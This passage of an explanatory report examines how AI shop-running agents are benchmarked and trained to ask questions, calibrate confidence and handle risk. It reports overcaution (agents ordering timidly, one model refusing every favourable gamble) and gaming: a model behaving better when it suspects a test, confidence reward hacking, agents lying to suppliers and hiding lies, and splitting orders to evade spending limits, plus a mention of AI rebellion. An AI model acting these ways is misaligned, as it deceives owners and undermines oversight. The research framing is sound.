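HiL-Bench (2026) scores the timing of questions more directly. It hides gaps and contradictions in programming and database tasks, and the agent discovers them only as it works. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it showed with full information when it had to decide for itself whether to ask. The score combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of the gaps that it asks about:

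Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a task has four gaps and an agent asks ten questions that cover all four, *P* is 0.4, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.57. An agent that asked only two questions, each covering a different gap, would score 0.67. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything.

This formula treats all gaps as equally important, which would be a mistake in a shop. Suppose one gap will cost the firm $2,000 if unresolved, three others will cost $40 each, and each question takes $25 worth of the owner's time. An agent that asks only about the large gap scores 0.4 and costs the owner $145 in total, while one that asks only about the three small gaps scores 0.86 and costs the owner $2,075.

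### What a better test would record

Parts of a better test already exist. E-Commerce Bench reports bankruptcies separately, along with the share of its peak wealth each firm later lost. ERPBench reports regret relative to the best tested model. Since all the tested models might do badly, expert strategies like those in Business Arena would be a stronger standard.

A tester could combine these by running the same shop through several scenarios without telling the agent which one it is in. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns show each agent's regret in brackets.

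| Scenario | Expert strategy | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $20,000 | $19,000 ($1,000) | $14,000 ($6,000) |
| Main supplier closes | $12,000 | $3,000 ($9,000) | $10,000 ($2,000) |
| Customers stop coming for three months | $5,000 | −$500, bankrupt ($5,500) | $3,500 ($1,500) |

A test that ran only the ordinary year would rank A first. With all three scenarios, an owner can see that A does well only when nothing goes wrong, and can decide whether B's protection is worth giving up $5,000 in a good year. As in robust decision making, the owner doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is. The tester would have to write new scenarios regularly, because models will learn any that stay in use.

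A test of judgment about irreversible commitments needs to include some large ones, such as a lease or a year's supply contract. Pan and colleagues built software that can save the market, the agent's files and its context window at any moment, then restart from there repeatedly. A tester could stop the pottery shop just before it signs its annual contract and continue in two ways. In one, the agent reads that the ministry will announce its decision in two weeks. In the other, it reads that the ministry has postponed its review indefinitely. An agent with good judgment should be more willing to wait in the first case. One that nearly always waits in both is cautious by habit, and one that nearly always signs in both is ignoring what it could learn.

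The same tool could estimate how much each question is worth in dollars. The tester would restart from the moment before a question, let some copies of the agent ask it and make the others decide alone. If the shops whose agents asked finish with $60 more on average and the owner's time costs $25, the question was worth asking. The tester could also look for questions the agent should have asked but didn't, by giving some copies the owner's answer unprompted. Both tests would take many runs, because one lucky sale could easily change a shop's total by more than $60.

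The simulated owner should answer after a realistic delay and sometimes not know the answer. If a language model made the owner's decisions freely, a persuasive agent might talk it into approving anything. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules determine what suppliers will accept, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. Fan and colleagues chose this design so that eloquent agents could not argue suppliers below their lowest price. It would work equally well for a simulated owner.

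Test results should list irreversible losses and losses to outsiders in separate columns. A tester can record how much money the agent committed before learning something that would have changed its decision, and how much of that money it could recover. The results should also show invented quotes, unpaid refunds and inflated sales, even when these raise the agent's balance.

### Agents that suspect a test

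Claude Fable 5.2 spent much of its simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 wondering whether it was being tested. 新智元 reports that it remembered the paper about the benchmark, including that every product has a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes its twelfth-place finish partly to this reluctance to take risks, and partly to weak bargaining and trouble keeping track of things.

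Fable's suspicions were partly correct, because suppliers may cheat or close, according to the test's public description. A small first order is a sensible way to check an unknown supplier. Once the supplier has delivered reliably, an agent that keeps ordering small amounts gives up the discount and learns little. But a tester can't tell from the balance whether Fable would be as timid in a real shop or was reacting to the simulation.

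An agent can also look better than it is when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. Results from one artificial task may not apply to shops, but an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still invent quotes for a real supplier.

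Anthropic looks for this problem by examining its models' internal activity as well as their words. It found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

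A business test could measure that change by running each scenario with and without a line announcing the test, and reporting the difference in order sizes, lies and questions to the owner. An agent that already suspects a test would show little difference, so the tester would have to make the version without the announcement more convincing. Real emails and sales records from a closed shop would help, and would give the agent less to recall from a published paper. Trials with real customers, such as Andon Labs' MMM-Bench, offer another check, but a model may suspect that those are tests too.

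## Training an agent to hedge, ask and hold back

When a business test shows that an agent orders too timidly or never consults its owner, developers usually use reinforcement learning to change that behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Whether it learns sensible caution depends largely on what is rewarded.

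### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids disasters nobody has defined for it. The agent starts with many world-models, each a complete account of how actions lead to results and rewards. It gives every model a weight and raises the weights of those that predict events well.

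Before acting, the agent ranks the models by weight and selects them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level, β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and picks the plan for which that figure is highest. This rule is maxmin expected utility with a set of models that changes as evidence comes in.

Suppose a shop agent can reorder from its old supplier or pay a new one in advance. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

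| Model of the new supplier | Weight | Reward for using the old supplier | Reward for prepaying the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Often late | 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Keeps the money and vanishes | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

If β is 0.9, the agent keeps only the top two models. The worst result from prepaying is then 0.6, so it prepays. If β is 0.97, it also has to include the model in which the new supplier is fraudulent, so it stays with the old supplier.

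The agent can also let a mentor choose an action for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, favoring likelier ones, and uses them to estimate what it would earn by letting the mentor decide. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever that worst-case value is zero, which means every plan could end in disaster.

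Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety theorem shows that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

The proof relies on a copy of the true world in which rewards drop to zero forever once the event occurs. The agent can't rule out this copy before the event, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true world. As long as the copy stays in the agent's set, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the weight it gave the copy at the start. If *w* is one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 keeps the chance to at most 1 percent, but a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing.

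A small firm can't meet all the conditions. The collection has to include the true world, and one broad enough to cover a shop's customers, suppliers and government would be far too large to compute with. The results on earnings and deferring hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the Stockholm café could have run out of money first. The theorem's guarantee against disaster also requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause one. A real owner may be asleep, or may approve a ruinous contract.

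The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. In a new shop, the first lease, the first employee and the first sale of a new product are all unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave nearly everything to the owner. Cohen and Hutter suggest a partial remedy of letting the mentor make the decisions for a while before the agent takes over. An owner could run the shop for a season while the agent watched.

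### Rewarding honest confidence

An agent can apply the asking threshold only if it can estimate accurately how likely it is to be wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, so it doesn't train the model to express doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. They used the reward

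correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70 percent chance of being right, it earns 0.49 on average by saying 0.7 and only 0.40 by claiming certainty. The reward is highest when the model gives its likeliest answer and an honest confidence.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary training. On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any training.

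A gap of 21 points is still too large for many of a shop's decisions. If asking the owner costs $25 and the owner catches 80 percent of mistakes, asking about a possible $2,000 loss is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1.6 percent. An agent whose estimates are this rough can't tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance, so it can't tell which side of that threshold it is on.

Punishing false confidence more heavily can make it worthwhile for a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the squared penalty, and the model has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly. An honest attempt scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and found that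 it can arise on practical datasets. They worked out which rewards prevent it, including Damani's. Some of these rewards punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which would suit a firm where a needless question costs $25 and a bad contract costs thousands.

A shop agent could also cheat by influencing the events it forecasts. If it predicts that fewer than ten sandwiches will sell, it can make this come true by ordering nine. Developers should therefore score its confidence on events it can't control, such as whether a delivery will arrive on time.

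### Rewarding the right questions

Suppose an owner sends an agent requests for stock. If the agent doesn't ask what the owner meant, it orders the right goods for 98 percent of clear requests and 50 percent of vague ones. If it asks, it always orders the right goods. In training, it earns 1 point for a right order and nothing for a wrong one, and loses *k* points for each question. Asking therefore changes its expected reward by 0.02 − *k* for a clear request and 0.5 − *k* for a vague one.

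| Penalty per question | Clear request | Vague request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.125 | Goes ahead | Asks |
| 0.6 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The agent always asks if the penalty for asking is too small, and never asks if it is too large. The middle penalty is right if a question costs the owner $25 and a wrong order costs $200. But if a wrong order costs $2,000, the agent should ask even about clear requests, because a 2 percent chance of error costs $40 on average, more than the $25 question. If a wrong order costs $40, the agent should never ask. An agent trained with one fixed penalty would behave the same way in all three cases, so the reward should be measured in dollars instead of right and wrong orders.

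In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty for asking a question and told the model how large it was. The reward was the answer's accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, minus that penalty for each question and a separate penalty for long answers. One ambiguous query was how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's.

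| Cost per question | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, only told the cost | Gemini 3 Flash, only told the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% asked | 24% asked | 34% asked |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but adjusted less than the much smaller trained model. The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties it had not been trained on, so an owner could raise the penalty before going on holiday and lower it afterwards.

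*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used questions about financial tables that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear. The model gained 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous and lost 0.3 for not asking. It also lost 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and got nothing extra for answering one directly. If the model thinks a question is ambiguous with probability *u*, asking earns 0.3*u* − 0.3(1 − *u*) on average and not asking earns −0.3*u*. Counting only these points, it should ask when *u* is above one third. Without the penalty for needless questions, it should always ask.

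The trained model asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. Prompts worked much less well. One made the same model ask every time, another made it never ask, and a third, which left the choice to the model, made it ask about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17 percent of the ambiguous questions. It had never asked before reinforcement learning, and training can't reinforce asking if the model never does it.

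Even 26 percent may be too many. About 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous questions and 218 clear ones. Most of its requests would waste the owner's time. A Gemma model with the same training would ask for clarification on about 130 ambiguous questions and 26 clear ones, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

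An agent also has to learn what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that models otherwise drift towards generic, safe questions. Li and colleagues therefore rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer. In one example, an untrained model asked for "more context" and made no progress, while the trained one asked which period the user meant.

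The simulated user was cooperative and had a precise goal. When a weaker model played the user, it gave a suitable reply in only one of the eight cases checked, and the agent trained with it asked for clarification on only 46 percent of the ambiguous questions. An agent trained with unreliable answers may therefore learn that asking is pointless, and real owners are often vague too.

### Training in many different markets

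An agent trained in one simulated market can memorise that market's odds. Developers can prevent this by changing the market between attempts, a technique from robotics called domain randomisation. A shop simulator could vary the share of dishonest suppliers, the dates of storms and how quickly customers lose interest. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library, includes domain randomisation and a harsher method, in which a second program learns to make the agent fail.

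In the earlier stocking example, the two methods would teach the agent to order different amounts. Random demand of 20, 60 or 100 with equal odds would teach it to order 60 units, while an opponent that chose the demand would teach it to order 20, as under maxmin. If the opponent could also send no customers, the agent would learn to order nothing, so the developer has to limit what the opponent can do. Random variation still depends on probabilities, because the developer decides how often each kind of market appears and the agent learns to do well on average across that mix.

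The library also describes SPiDR, a compromise that trains a robot in varied simulators and penalizes actions when the simulators disagree about what will happen next. In a shop, a similar penalty could discourage the agent from signing a year's contract whose result differs widely between simulated markets, without discouraging small, predictable orders.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a small tool-using model on requests with random variations, including typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but never on failures while a tool was running, such as timeouts. Training still closed about 27 percent of the accuracy gap that those failures caused, and the model did about as well as before on clean requests. It may have learned a general habit of retrying, which could be dangerous in a shop because an agent that resends an order after a timeout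 may buy the goods twice.

Training an agent in a single environment can even make it worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models on one of four tasks: online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores or laboratory experiments. As scores on the training task rose, scores on the others tended to fall. Adding irrelevant details to the models' input and letting them reason step by step each reduced this problem.

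Realism mattered less than the researchers expected. The box puzzle prepared models for the laboratory better than the household simulator did, even though the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. A developer training a shop agent may therefore gain more by including cluttered inboxes and long chains of decisions than by making the simulated shelves perfectly realistic.

### Training an attitude to risk

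Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to treat each additional dollar as worth less than the one before. The purpose is mainly safety, since an AI with bad goals but a strong dislike of risk might accept a modest, reliable payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. The same training methods might also produce a shop-running agent that avoids risking the whole business on one order.

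In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe option 2 percent of the time. This rose to about 70 percent after training on worked examples, 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity. Risk aversion learned at low stakes therefore carried over partly to much larger ones.

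Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a cautious character in the first person. One copy of a model had the description in its instructions. They trained another copy, which didn't, to respond the same way across 960 open-ended situations. The target attitude gave *x* dollars a utility of

*u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*).

Under this formula, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The agent should therefore choose a guaranteed $40 over that gamble, but choose a 75 percent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

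The researchers then changed the form of the test by describing odds in words, hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work, making the model act through a tool, or letting it divide a budget freely. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, while versions trained directly on lists of gambles did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. With two Gemma models, the versions trained on lists did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of close decisions. All four models became more inclined towards quick rewards, which would be bad for a shop that needs to build up regular customers.

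The training carried over less well to gambles with a user's money, which matter most here because a shop agent spends its owner's money. The formula would also need adjusting to the size of the firm. Under the current formula, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth only $69, and replacing the $1,000 with $1 million would barely change that. If the 0.01 became 0.0001, the $1,000 gamble would be worth $488, which a shop with $20,000 might find more reasonable.

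Some models also become more risk-averse as the stakes grow. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes, and about 15 percent at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent. An owner who tests an agent on $50 orders therefore can't assume it will treat risk the same way when it considers a lease.

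A developer can train one model for owners with different attitudes to risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input, which the user can change without retraining the model. An owner who had mortgaged a house could set it higher than one with large savings.

These methods mostly train an agent's attitude to risk when the odds are known. Replacing "80 percent" with "likely" makes the odds vague, but none of these experiments trained an agent to choose when it couldn't list the possible outcomes.

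### When the reward teaches the wrong lesson

Agents in simulated markets have lied to suppliers for better prices, and training on the final balance alone would reward every lie that worked. If a false quote earns $50 and the developer's software catches one in five, a fine has to exceed $250 to deter lying. But if the agent learns to hide its lies until the software catches only one in twenty, a $250 fine costs it an average of $12.50 per lie, and lying is profitable again. A simulator should therefore check every quote against the prices suppliers actually offered, which is easier there than in a real market.

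A bankruptcy rule can also distort the agent's choices. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* finds that when agents have to stop once their resources run out, their choices can diverge from what the person they act for wants. Suppose a firm has $100 and must have $150 by Friday to keep trading. A safe job would bring the total to $120, while a gamble has a 30 percent chance of bringing it to $200 and otherwise loses everything. An agent rewarded only for staying in business would gamble, leaving the owner with $60 on average instead of $120.

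Luck can make the worse decision look better, even when profit is measured accurately. Suppose the firm buying 100 units can choose between a reliable supplier and a cheap one that fails 15 percent of the time. With the cheap supplier, the firm earns $400 if the supplier delivers and loses $600 if it fails, for an average of $250. With the reliable supplier, the firm always earns $300, which is better on average. But the cheap supplier is more profitable in 85 percent of cases, and has about a 20 percent chance of filling ten orders in a row without failing. If the developer compares single results and trains the agent on whichever choice earned more, the agent will mostly learn from the worse decision.

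*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) reduces this problem by finding the sequence of actions that reliably earns a good reward before choosing examples to train on. Berant and colleagues similarly averaged over the possible meanings of each question, so that a model didn't get credit for guessing the right one by chance. A shop simulator could test each decision over hundreds of possible months, but a decision in a real shop plays out only once, so training on real profits would need many more decisions to separate skill from luck. A human or AI judge could grade the agent's reasoning instead, but the agent might then learn to sound prudent without being prudent.

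Averaging still covers only the futures that the simulator contains. A developer can widen that range by simulating the damage instead of its cause. For example, an agent trained on months without customers might learn to keep a cash reserve. For situations that nobody included, training can at best teach habits such as starting small and asking when nothing looks familiar. Zhou's agent shows that such transfer is possible but limited, since nearly three quarters of the gap remained. Cohen and Hutter's agent handles new situations more directly by leaving them to its mentor, but the mentor must be available and know what to do.

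### Training, instructions or hard limits

Instructions are the easiest way to make an agent cautious, and the owner can change them in a minute. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four models behaved cautiously when their instructions described a cautious character, whereas training worked much more easily on the Gemma models than on the Qwen ones. Instructions are also a good place for facts about a particular owner, such as whether keeping the staff matters more than keeping the savings. But a long conversation can push instructions out of the context window or weaken their effect, and the experiments on asking suggest that models are poor at taking a stated price per question into account.

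Training is useful because the behaviour doesn't depend on a written instruction staying in the agent's context, and it can extend to situations nobody thought to write a rule for. But trained behaviour is slower and more expensive to change than a written instruction. Li and colleagues needed about 22 hours on eight powerful chips to train a model far smaller than the leading ones. Most shop owners rent a model they can't retrain, so they depend on its developer to teach it good judgment.

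A hard spending limit works no matter how badly the agent reasons or what a customer has persuaded it to believe. It is the best protection against ruin because the owner can set it below the loss that would close the firm. But the limit applies equally to good and bad $600 orders, and it doesn't help the agent see when to split an order between suppliers. If the limit is very low, the agent will also miss good opportunities.

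Owners can use spending limits to catch what training misses. Suppose an owner sends two unclear requests for large orders each month, and the agent asks about 87 percent of them. It would still go ahead without asking about three times a year, and a limit on each payment could hold those orders until the owner reviews them. A weekly limit on total spending matters even more for an agent trained to maximise profit, which may learn to split one $800 order into two $400 orders to stay under the payment limit.
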